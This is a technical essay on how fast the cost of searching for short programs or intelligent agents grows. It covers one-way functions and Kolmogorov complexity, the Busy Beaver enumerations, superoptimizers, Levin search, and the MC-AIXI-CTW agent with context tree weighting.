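Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, linked one-way functions to program search. They proved that one-way functions exist exactly when it is "mildly" hard, on average, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints an n-bit string within t steps, where t grows polynomially with n. Mildly hard means that every efficient algorithm fails on at least a certain fraction of strings, which may be as small as one in n² or some higher fixed power of n.

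One half of the proof turns program search into a one-way function. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Inverting it means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string. Anyone who could do this reliably could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be the length of the shortest program.

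The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The longer string has a short program, consisting of the generator and the seed, while a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that always computed the shortest length could therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that is only usually right might fail on these rare strings, so Liu and Pass designed a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough to prevent this. The equivalence also holds if the algorithm has to find the shortest program, not just its length.

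Only a polynomial-time search would contradict the existence of one-way functions, and the 2002 claim does not require one. But even a moderately small exponent would make today's ciphers breakable if it applied to all data. A blind search for the 128-bit key of a known cipher has 2^128 candidates. A search with an effective exponent of 0.3 would have only about 360 billion, which could be tested in six minutes at a billion per second. The claim can therefore hold only for some kinds of data, unless today's ciphers are far weaker than they appear.

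### Natural data

Liu and Pass's theorem is about uniformly random strings, which are unlike text or photographs. Almost all of them are incompressible, so an algorithm that always answers "n bits" for an n-bit string is almost always close to correct. For 1,000-bit strings, it is off by more than about 20 bits in at most one case in a million. The rare strings with hidden structure are what make the problem difficult.

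A later paper, *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), allows other distributions and shows that one-way functions exist if and only if near-optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. But that distribution may consist of something like encrypted messages, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text is hard to compress. Goldberg and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning. Standard cryptographic assumptions rule out any efficient method that provably learns everything a circuit of moderate size can compute, but the methods people use in practice have no such guarantee, so their success doesn't contradict those assumptions.

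Hirahara and Nanashima give a positive result, which Goldberg and colleagues describe in detail. If a computer could efficiently estimate time-limited complexity, it could also predict sequences in polynomial time about as well as Solomonoff induction does. For a source whose program has s bits, the number of observations needed would grow only in proportion to s, apart from factors for accuracy and the size of each observation. The doubling would then disappear. But if such efficient estimation were possible, one-way functions would not exist.

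Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, avoid that assumption. Their learner labels a stream of observations, and the correct labelling rule comes from a limited class. A single algorithm succeeds on every stream that some program generates within a given polynomial time limit, without knowing which program. They compare it to Levin search. The learner trains on artificial streams from a universal simulator, and the bound on its mistakes contains a term of roughly

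D · T / log₂(1 + N/T)

where T is the number of observations, N is the number of artificial streams, and D measures how poorly the simulator matches the real process. For a universal simulator, D should be about the length s of the program behind the real stream, since a random program matches it with a probability of about 2^(−s). The term then drops below T, the number of mistakes of a learner that is always wrong, only once N/T exceeds about 2^s. For a 40-bit process this means about a trillion artificial streams per observation, so the doubling is back. Voitovych and colleagues prove that the trade-off between samples and simulator quality is essentially the best possible.

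The bound is far better if the simulator can continue the actual stream from any point instead of always starting over. The number of mistakes then grows only with the square root of T · (1 + D). If one-way functions exist, such continuations are hard to compute for a universal simulator, but they are easy for some families of physical processes, including linear systems with random noise. The most promising defense of a small exponent seems to be that the world consists mostly of processes like these, in which case prediction may take little compute even though encryption is secure. No theorem shows that the world is like this, and a method that relies on it no longer covers all programs.

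### Kosoy's conjecture

In the post that opened the LessWrong discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, treats designing an AGI as an optimization problem. The goal is to find the program that scores highest on a mathematical measure of intelligence, not just one that predicts. She conjectures that the problem's difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the program.

Kosoy supports this with analogies to NP-complete problems but doesn't claim to have a proof. For example, Solomonoff induction over programs that run for at most T steps takes about T · 2^T time, but under certain assumptions it becomes tractable for a machine that can solve NP-complete problems instantly. She also compares an AGI to a magic wand, since people could delegate every other problem to it. She notes that mathematics tends to rule out such universal solutions.

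Evolution is an obvious counterexample, because it produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy answers that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Even a very improbable event happens somewhere in an infinite universe, and observers exist only where this one happened. This would explain our existence if the conjecture were true, but it is no evidence for the conjecture. Evolution also had more feedback than pass-or-fail tests provide, since animals with slightly better brains could leave more offspring. One commenter pointed out that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent too, which makes a single lucky step an unlikely explanation.

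Other commenters questioned what the conjecture would imply. A problem can be NP-complete and still be easy except in extremely large cases. Kosoy agreed that AGI might be exponentially hard in general while "human-level is still feasible given practically available resources". Another commenter objected that complexity theory is a poor guide to reaching a fixed level of intelligence. This objection is serious because the theory describes how the resources needed grow as problems get larger, whereas human-level intelligence is a single target. Even a proof of the conjecture would not show how many resources that target requires.

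A more technical point was that "search for an AGI, then run it" is a very short program, so in a sense an AGI has low complexity however hard it is to find. Kosoy replied that her measure of intelligence takes running time into account, so a program that spends ages searching before it does anything useful would score badly. That is a good answer, and it also shows that the 2002 claim requires a program that is fast as well as short.

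Several commenters also noted that simple heuristics often do well on NP-complete problems. Another replied that if P does not equal NP, then for many of these problems it is hard to find even approximate solutions above a certain quality. Nobody knows whether human-level intelligence would fall above or below such a threshold.

### Simplicity bias

Rogers linked the smaller exponent to low-entropy data. Some support for this comes from research on *simplicity bias*, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis described in 2018. They studied maps that turn inputs into outputs, such as the folding of an RNA sequence into a shape. If someone picks inputs at random, the probability of getting output x is at most about

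2^(−a·K(x) − b)

where K(x) is now an estimate of the output's complexity, for example from a compression program, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits can have a probability of up to one in 1,024, while for 40 bits the limit is about one in a trillion.

This resembles the coding theorem but doesn't require a universal machine. The map must be simple and have many more inputs than outputs, as *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains in applying the idea to neural networks. Later work, such as *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024), extended the idea. Researchers don't fully understand which maps show the bias, according to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022).

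An upper limit on an output's probability sets a lower limit on the number of random trials needed to find it, so complex outputs still take exponentially many trials. Simple outputs can also take many trials. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out that many of them are far less likely than the limit allows. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that these outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Such inputs are rare, so even the combined probability of these outputs is small. A randomly generated output is therefore usually about as likely as the limit allows, but the particular simple output that someone needs may be far less likely.

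The slope a depends on how one measures complexity. An estimate that gives values twice as high yields a slope half as steep for the same map and the same probabilities. The slope is therefore not a reliable effective exponent, and a = 0.3 does not establish that the limit halves only about every three bits. For the same reason, a slope measured for RNA cannot show how much computation it would take to find an intelligent program.

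Simplicity bias makes it plausible that natural processes often produce data with short descriptions. This supports Rogers's argument, but low entropy doesn't guarantee that the underlying rule is easy to find. For example, a cipher might determine where 1s appear in a stream that is about 99% zeros. Even if the positions were random, the stream would have only about 0.08 bits of entropy per symbol, yet predicting the 1s would mean breaking the cipher. A program that always predicts zero would still be right 99% of the time, so low entropy makes it easy to find a crude rule that does fairly well. But such rules may not add up to human-level intelligence, since much of what makes people intelligent may lie in the cases that crude rules get wrong.

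### Quantum search

Using Grover's algorithm, a quantum computer can find one correct string among N with about √N tests. A program search over 2^l candidates then needs about 2^(l/2) tests, which halves the exponent. For pass-or-fail tests, this is the largest gain quantum mechanics permits.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) applies a related method to a simplified speed prior that considers only programs as long as the data. For n bits of data, the method reduces the running time from about n^4 · 2^n to about n^4 · 2^(n/2). Catt and Hutter also tried to get an exponential speedup by estimating the prior from repeated quantum measurements. But the probabilities can be as small as 2^(−n), and measuring them accurately enough takes time proportional to 2^(2n), which is longer than an ordinary computer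 takes.

Catt and Hutter consider an exponential gain unlikely. They suspect, but have not proved, that computing this speed prior is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. If they are right, a fast quantum algorithm for it would overturn a widely held belief in complexity theory. They also propose a modified prior that a quantum computer could calculate exponentially faster, but it is only conjectured to predict nearly as well as the original.

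With 2^60 tests, a quantum search could cover programs of 120 bits instead of 60, and the 1,000-bit program with 950 free bits would take about 34 million tests. A million-bit program with no free bits would still need 2^500,000 tests. Quantum searches also gain less from additional machines. A million quantum computers that each search a millionth of the candidates finish only a thousand times sooner than one, while a million ordinary computers finish a million times sooner. The 2002 reply was almost certainly about ordinary computer chips, on which a blind search gets no quantum speedup.

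## Growth measured in exhaustive searches

In a few small domains, researchers have covered every program up to a certain size, which shows how fast the work grows. The effective exponents are above 0.6, with one exception that depends on a hand-picked set of instructions.

### The fifth Busy Beaver value

The best-documented search of this kind covers Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, following a table of instructions. For each state and each symbol it can read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1962, Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states can take before it stops, if it starts on a tape of zeros. The maximum, among machines that do stop, is the Busy Beaver value S(n).

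No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because we could also use it to determine which programs ever stop. Some individual values can still be proved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870. They worked through bbchallenge, an online collaboration whose members mostly have no academic post. One member released the full proof in 2024, written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

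A five-state machine has ten table entries. Each entry holds one of 20 possible instructions or is empty, and the machine stops if it reaches an empty entry. That makes 21^10 machines, about 16.7 trillion, so it takes 43.9 bits to specify one.

Blanchard and colleagues had to examine only 181,385,789 of the machines. Their method starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it, making one copy of the machine for each possible instruction. If the first instruction tells the machine to move right and stay in its starting state, it will run to the right forever, so the method can discard all 21^9 machines that begin this way (about 794 billion) at once. The method also numbers the states in the order in which the machine first uses them, so it never examines two machines that differ only in the names of their states, and it counts a machine and its mirror image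 as one.

Renaming and mirroring account for at most a factor of 48. The remaining factor of about 1,900 comes from leaving irrelevant entries empty and dropping machines with no empty entries, which can never stop.

The machine counts below come from Blanchard and colleagues, except the six-state total. That total, the sizes in bits and the exponents come from simple arithmetic.

| States | All machines | Left after pruning | Effective exponent |
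|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 (12.7 bits) | 61 (5.9 bits) | 0.47 |
| 3 | 4.8 million (22.2 bits) | 5,417 (12.4 bits) | 0.56 |
| 4 | 7.0 billion (32.7 bits) | 858,909 (19.7 bits) | 0.60 |
| 5 | 16.7 trillion (43.9 bits) | 181,385,789 (27.4 bits) | 0.62 |
| 6 | 6.0 × 10^16 (55.7 bits) | about 33 billion (34.9 bits) | 0.63 |

The exponent rises with size, although it seems to be levelling off. From one row to the next, each added bit of table adds between 0.64 and 0.70 bits of work, so the work doubles about every one and a half bits. bbchallenge enumerated about 24 billion two-state, six-symbol machines, whose tables are the same size as those of the six-state, two-symbol machines in the last row. That count gives almost the same exponent, 0.62.

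Most of this saving comes from the wasteful way the tables encode programs. The method skips only machines that duplicate another machine or obviously never stop, and it must still examine every other machine. In an encoding that left out the skipped machines, a five-state machine would take 27.4 bits and the exponent would be one.

### Why six states stall

Checking the finished Coq proof took about 13 hours on a standard laptop, or a quarter of a millisecond per Turing machine. Splitting the work among 13 processor cores and using a faster part of Coq later cut the time to 45 minutes. Nearly 97% of the Turing machines either stop soon or fall into a simple loop, which a program can detect.

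The collaboration took two years to design the methods for the rest. No general method worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof, one of them almost 7,000 lines long. Another of the thirteen settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.4 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989 with a search that took about ten days, but proving that no other machine runs longer and still stops took another 35 years.

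With six states there are about 180 times as many machines to examine, which is still manageable, but some of them encode open mathematical problems. One of these, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies even numbers by 3/2, while it multiplies odd numbers by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,395, but nobody has proved that it never happens, and the problem resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture.

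Running the machines longer doesn't settle such cases. According to *BB(6)*, the bbchallenge collaboration has simulated every undecided six-state machine for 10^13 steps. The current record holder stops only after a number of steps greater than a power tower of twos whose height is itself a power tower of 65,536 twos. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided, or 608 if machines that clearly have the same halting outcome are counted as one.

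AI systems have helped more with these machines than with five-state ones. In a similar contest for Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, bbchallenge credits Claude Opus 4.6 with proving that all 140 undecided programs of one size never stop. This kind of help reduces the work per candidate but not the number of candidates.

The problems get worse as the machines get larger. One 25-state machine, which takes about 333 bits, stops if and only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Another, with 748 states or about 17,000 bits, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, so those axioms can't establish the value of S(748).

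A search for an agent can stop running each program after t steps, as Levin search does in each phase, without determining whether the program would eventually halt. This explosion in computation per candidate is therefore largely specific to the Busy Beaver problem. AIXItl also avoids it by excluding every program without a short proof.

Even leaving proofs aside, the number of machines soon becomes too large. In 2025, the bbchallenge collaboration finished enumerating the seven-state machines, whose tables take 68 bits. Its review of the year, *TYBR* (2025), reports that almost 86 million were undecided at first. In *Work on BB Domains*, a page on the project's wiki, the contributor RobinCodes expects eight states to take a very long time. The largest classes that may still be possible have tables of 74 to 81 bits, and anything larger is probably beyond current technology.

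### Five-state machines with a time limit

In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues ran five-state machines for at most 500 steps and counted how often each output appeared. By the coding theorem, an output that many programs produce also has a short program, so the counts give an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. Ordinary compression programs can't estimate it for very short strings.

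Their machines stop by entering a special state, which allows 22 instructions per table entry and 22^10 machines, or 44.6 bits. Counting mirror-image machines only once and excluding those that stop or loop on their first instruction reduced the total to 4/11 of that number. Of the remaining machines, 42% had no instruction to stop, so the program skipped them too. That left 5.56 trillion machines, or 42.3 bits, for an effective exponent of 42.3/44.6, or 0.95.

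This is about 31,000 times as many machines as Blanchard and colleagues examined, although the two classes are nearly the same size. The main reason is that Soler-Toscano and colleagues filled in each machine's whole table before running it, so they ran many machines that differed only in entries the machines never used. The number of machines a search has to examine can therefore depend heavily on whether it fills in each program before or while running it.

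The five-state search took 18 days on 25 processors, or 450 processor-days, with each processor handling about 140,000 machines per second. The four-state search had taken 226 minutes with the same shortcuts. If the four-state search ran on a single processor of the same kind, which the paper doesn't specify, the five-state search took about 2,900 times as much processor time. The tables had grown by 11.2 bits, and 2^11.2 is about 2,400, so the measured time roughly doubled with each added bit.

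The gain was modest. The four-state machines had produced every string of up to eight bits, and the five-state machines produced every string of up to eleven. Soler-Toscano and colleagues expected exponentially more computing power to lengthen the strings only linearly.

To see how much the 500-step limit had missed, the researchers ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 stopped after step 500. From a curve fitted to the running times, they estimated the chance that a machine which eventually stops needs more than 500 steps at about 6 × 10^(−173). That can't be right, since 50 machines in their own sample did so, and the Busy Beaver winner runs for 47 million steps. The error hardly affects the output counts, because late finishers are so rare. But a time limit is riskier in a search for one exceptional program, and this one would have missed the Busy Beaver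 winner.

### The shortest machine code

A superoptimizer looks for the shortest sequence of processor instructions that does a given job. Massalin described the first one in *Superoptimizer* in 1987. It takes a working piece of machine code and generates every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that does the same thing as the original.

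Massalin's first version compared logical formulas to prove that a candidate program was equivalent to the original. It could test about 40 programs per second, which was enough for sequences of three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs and compared the results with the original's. Most wrong candidates failed on the first or second input, so it could test 50,000 programs per second. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a candidate is equivalent, so Massalin checked the results by hand and had not yet found a wrong one.

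One task was to return 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler needed nine instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version that has no jumps and relies on how the processor carries digits when it adds and subtracts.

Massalin's superoptimizer reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours on a 16 MHz processor. At 50,000 tests per second, five hours would allow 900 million tests, or about 2^30. That is enough to test every 12-instruction sequence only if each position has fewer than six choices on average. The processor had far more instructions, but Massalin usually allowed only some of them, and the superoptimizer skipped any sequence containing a part that a shorter sequence could replace.

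Instructions in the compiled example took 16 bits each, so a sequence of 12 has 192 bits, and 2^30 tests correspond to an effective exponent of about 0.15. Massalin doesn't report how much of this reduction came from the choice of instructions and how much from skipping sequences. Skipping sequences with a part that a shorter one could replace loses nothing, because no shortest program contains such a part. But when instructions are left out, the search finds only the shortest program that doesn't use them, which may not be the shortest overall.

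The longest program the superoptimizer produced has 18 instructions and converts an eight-digit decimal number to binary. It consists of pieces with six, eight and four instructions, and Massalin had the superoptimizer work up from two digits to four and then to eight. At six choices per instruction, searching for all 18 at once would have taken about 64 years, while searching for the three pieces separately would have taken about 35 seconds in total. But to split the search this way, someone first had to know which intermediate results to look for. Researchers later tried to make searches build on earlier solutions automatically.

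Five years later, Granlund and Kenner (1992) returned to the idea in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* and noted that hardly anyone had mentioned it since.

### Levin search for simple neural networks

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber used a version of Levin search to look for neural networks that a short program could describe, first in *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1995) and then in a longer paper in 1997. In one task, a network with 100 inputs had to learn from three examples to count how many of its inputs were 1. The network multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and adds up the results, so it counts correctly if every weight is 1. Three examples are far too few to determine 100 separate weights, but a very short program can set them all to 1.

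According to cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, a recent re-implementation, the 1997 search chose from 13 instructions and found a four-instruction program after testing between 100,000 and a million programs. There are only 28,561 sequences of four such instructions. The search drew programs at random, so it presumably repeated many of them. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) also reproduced the 1997 experiments.

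Unlike the original, the re-implementation looks for a program that does the counting itself instead of one that writes weights, and it tests programs in a fixed order. It also uses a smaller language, with eight instructions of three bits each. The solution has five instructions, or 15 bits. It starts with a total of zero and adds each input bit in turn. The program got all 200 new test inputs right.

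The search took about one second on a laptop. It ran programs 770,603 times, although only 299,592 different programs fit within its limit of six instructions, because Levin search restarts programs in later phases. The solution is 15 bits long and needs 402 steps. Levin search orders programs by length plus the log of running time, which here is 15 + log₂ 402, or about 23.7, so it found the solution in phase 24. The whole search took 5.8 million steps, less than half the 13 million given by 2^15 × 402.

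In a second task, the program had to add up the positions of the 1s instead of counting them. Again, cybertronai used three examples to find a program that was correct on 200 new inputs.

These successes depend on a convenient language. One of its eight instructions reads the next input bit and moves on, and another repeats the loop as long as there is input left, so most of the solution is already built in. In Python, `print(input().count("1"))` does the same job but takes 25 characters, or 200 bits, which is far too long for a blind search to find. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced the earlier language with a set of wave frequencies that together determine the weights. They described the earlier language as similar to assembler, the notation for processor instructions, and considered the new one more natural and often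 more practical.

Even in the convenient language, each added instruction makes the search eight times as long. If finding a 15-bit solution takes one second, finding a 30-bit solution that runs equally fast takes about nine hours, and finding a 60-bit one takes more than a million years.

### The growth rates compared

The exponents and growth factors below are again arithmetic, and those for the superoptimizer are rough estimates.

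| Search | Largest size | Programs tested | Effective exponent | Growth in number of programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy Beaver | 5 states, 43.9 bits | 1.8 × 10^8 | 0.62 | 211-fold from 4 to 5 states | 13 hours, one laptop |
| Output counts | 5 states, 44.6 bits | 5.6 × 10^12 | 0.95 | about 2,700-fold from 4 to 5 states | 18 days, 25 processors |
| Superoptimizer | 12 instructions, 192 bits | about 10^9 | 0.15 | up to sixfold per instruction | several hours, 16 MHz processor |
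| Levin search for counting | 5 instructions, 15 bits | 7.7 × 10^5, with repeats | 1 | eightfold per instruction | one second, one laptop |

None of these figures supports an exponent small enough for long programs. The million-bit program in the earlier example would require an exponent of at most 0.00004, and even the superoptimizer's is several thousand times that.

The tests also took far less computation than testing an agent would. If each agent test took an hour on one processor, testing 181 million candidates would take about 20,700 processor-years. A large cluster could do this, but the search would cover only programs the size of a five-state machine.

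Some five-state machines count in unusual number systems that nobody designed into them. But every machine in the Busy Beaver search starts from an empty tape and receives no input, so the search can't show how long a program has to be before it can learn. None of the four searches used partial success to decide where to look next, and doing so might lower the exponent considerably.

### Progress as a level of complexity

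The AI researcher Arthur Franz has proposed using small programs to measure progress towards general intelligence. In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015), he argues that AI research tends to produce methods that solve complex but narrow tasks and fail to generalize. He would rather start with a method that solves every simple problem and then gradually increase the complexity.

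For Franz, solving a problem means finding a short program for given data. His test runs every program of up to L bits for a limited time and records the best program for each output, taking both length and running time into account. A compression method then gets only the outputs and has to find programs for them. Its score for an output x is

(length of x − length of the program it found) / (length of x − length of the best program)

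Suppose an output has 100 bits and its best program has 20. A method that finds a 40-bit program saves 60 of a possible 80 bits and scores 0.75. The measure of progress is the highest L at which the average score is still close to one.

Franz anticipates the objection that the number of programs grows exponentially with L. He replies that the enumeration only supplies test cases, and that the method being tested should work completely differently. He doubts that any existing method can compress all the outputs of programs of currently tractable length.

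This is a fair test of generality, because a method can't do well on it by specializing. But the test requires finding the best programs first, which Franz's procedure does by brute force. The scale therefore ends where exhaustive search does, and a method that could find much longer programs would score no higher than one that stops there. To measure progress beyond that point, researchers would have to choose long programs and use their outputs as tests. They wouldn't know whether a shorter program produces the same output, and the test would cover only the kinds of programs they thought of.

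## Agents that search a restricted class of models

If candidate models share parts, a computer can sometimes calculate an exact weighted average over all of them with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to try each one separately. A search has to try models with nothing in common one by one. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) used this averaging in the first practical approximation of AIXI. The agent learned several small games on a workstation, but its models of the world are much simpler than programs.

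### Context tree weighting

The method comes from data compression. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published *context tree weighting* in 1995 as a way to predict the next bit of a sequence. Its models, called prediction suffix trees, assign the next bit a probability based on the bits just before it. The simplest model always uses the same probability. Another uses one probability after a 0 and a different one after a 1. A more complicated model might also use the bit before that, but only if the last bit was a 1.

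A model that may look back at most D bits either ignores the past or splits on the last bit and uses a smaller model, of depth at most D − 1, for each of the two cases. The number of models is therefore

a(D) = a(D − 1)² + 1

with a(0) = 1. Each extra bit of depth roughly doubles the number of digits:

| Depth D | Number of models | Nodes updated per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
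| 3 | 26 | 4 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 6 |
| 32 | a number with about 760 million digits | 33 |
| 96 | a number with about 1.4 × 10^28 digits | 97 |

Depth 1 is small enough to work through by hand. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones so far, the method estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). This is ½ before the context has occurred and 5/6 after it has been followed by two 1s and no 0s.

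Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the first 0 serves only as context. The model that uses no context gives the other four bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8, which multiply to 3/128. The model that uses the last bit as context keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. A 1 followed a 0 twice, which gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and a 0 followed a 1 twice, which gives another 3/8. The product is 9/64, six times as high. Both models started with equal weight, so the odds are now six to one in favor of the second. The first model gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is a 1, and the second gives 5/6, so the weighted average is 11/14, or about 79%.

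The saving begins at depth 2. Four of the five models split on the last bit, and each combines one of two options for the bits after a 0 with one of two options for the bits after a 1. If the first two options give their bits the probabilities x₁ and x₂, and the other two give theirs y₁ and y₂, the four models together contribute

x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)

The right-hand side needs one multiplication instead of four. At depth 3, each bracket has five terms, so one multiplication covers 25 models. At depth 5, it covers 458,329.

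The computer stores all this in one tree with a node for every context. Each node above the bottom level averages the probability from its own counts with the product of the results from the two nodes below it. Because each average halves the weights, simple models get more weight, as they do under the universal prior. At depth 2, the model that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have 1/8 each. A new bit changes only the nodes whose context matches the latest bits, one at each depth. Veness and colleagues put the time for a direct calculation at about 2^(2^D), while context tree weighting gives exactly the same answer in time proportional to D.

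At depth 20, the largest models take about a million bits to describe. Processing ten million bits of experience takes about 210 million node updates, or 2^27.6. That gives an effective exponent of about 0.00003, within the limit of 0.00004 in the earlier example of a million-bit program. Memory grows no faster than the length of the history, so this is a documented case of the kind of efficiency Rogers claimed for his own engine. An exponent as small as the 2002 reply requires is therefore possible, at least for some classes of models.

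### The cost of planning ahead

An agent that predicts well still has to choose its actions. If it plans by brute force, the number of futures it has to examine grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as in Hutter's calculation. In tic-tac-toe, the agent chooses among nine squares, and there are 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the board with crosses, noughts and blanks. Looking nine steps ahead gives (9 × 19,683)^9 futures, or about 1.7 × 10^47. Most of them break the rules, but an agent that starts without knowing the rules can't exclude them.

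*Monte Carlo tree search* examines a sample of these futures. The version by Veness and colleagues repeats four steps for as long as time allows:

1. Starting from the present, choose an action, let the model draw a random observation and reward, and continue in this way through situations that earlier samples have reached.
2. On arriving at a new situation, add it to the tree.
3. From there, choose actions at random until the future reaches the planning horizon.
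4. Use the total reward to update the average for every situation and action along the way.

In step 1 the search favours actions that have done well, but also those it has rarely tried. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C · √(ln T / n)

where T is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. Suppose that after 100 visits one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over 10. With C = 1 they score 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second one again.

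For tic-tac-toe, 2,500 sampled futures per move were enough for near-optimal play. The averages over sampled futures provably converge to those of an exhaustive search, but only as the number of samples goes to infinity. If a reward depends on one exact sequence of 20 actions with four choices each, and no earlier feedback helps to find it, random sampling finds it about once in a trillion attempts. Sampling therefore avoids the exponential growth in computation only when good plans are common or when completing part of a good plan already earns a reward.

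### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

The complete agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses context trees as its model and Monte Carlo tree search as its planner. Veness and colleagues ran it on a machine with two quad-core 2.53 GHz Xeon processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. It received no rules, only bits for observations and rewards. First it explored, with many random actions, and then the researchers measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. A cycle is one action followed by one observation and reward. These are the resources they report for near-optimal performance:

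| Task | Tree depth | Cycles of experience | Futures sampled per action | Time per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 96 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
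| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This earns 0.25 per round on average, and the agent matched it. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the agent's opponent plays a strategy that nobody can exploit. The second player can earn at most 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent's 0.06 is optimal after rounding. The agent needed five million cycles of experience to reach this result, though a person can learn the game in minutes.

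Veness and colleagues also replaced the planner with a simpler one that samples random futures for each action without building a tree. In seven of the eight tasks, the average reward fell by at most 0.05. In the extended tiger task, where a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other, it fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but has to stand up to open a door, so it has to plan several steps ahead. The researchers concluded that in most of these modest tasks an accurate model mattered more than long plans. The results are therefore strong evidence for context trees as predictors in small worlds, but provide little evidence about planning in large ones.

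The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and it could smell food a few squares away. With trees of depth 96, a horizon of four steps and 500 sampled futures per move, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how close the agent came to it. Its score rose with experience and search time, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic that more computing power would improve it further.

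How the agent organizes its trees also seems to matter. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper from the same project, used a single tree for all the bits of an observation and reward, and lists a million cycles for rock-paper-scissors. The version in the table has a separate tree for each bit and is listed with 10,000 cycles, although it also sampled fewer futures per action.

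### What the trees leave out

In exchange for this efficiency, the agent can learn only what a context tree can express. Suppose that in each round a light is on or off at random, 19 random bits follow, and the last bit of the round is 1 if the light was on. If `h` is a Python list of past bits, the six-character expression `h[-20]` predicts the last bit. A context tree can't skip the 19 random bits, because it reaches older bits only by splitting on all the newer ones. It therefore needs a separate count for each of 2^20 (about a million) contexts. After 100,000 rounds, the agent would have seen fewer than a tenth of them, and it could only guess the last bit in a new one.

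Restricting the class of models replaces an exponential need for computation with an exponential need for experience. Each update still takes little computation, but the agent needs more than a million rounds to learn a rule that a person might spot in ten. No tree of fixed depth can learn to predict the digits of π, however much experience the agent has. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could not realistically handle real images or sound.

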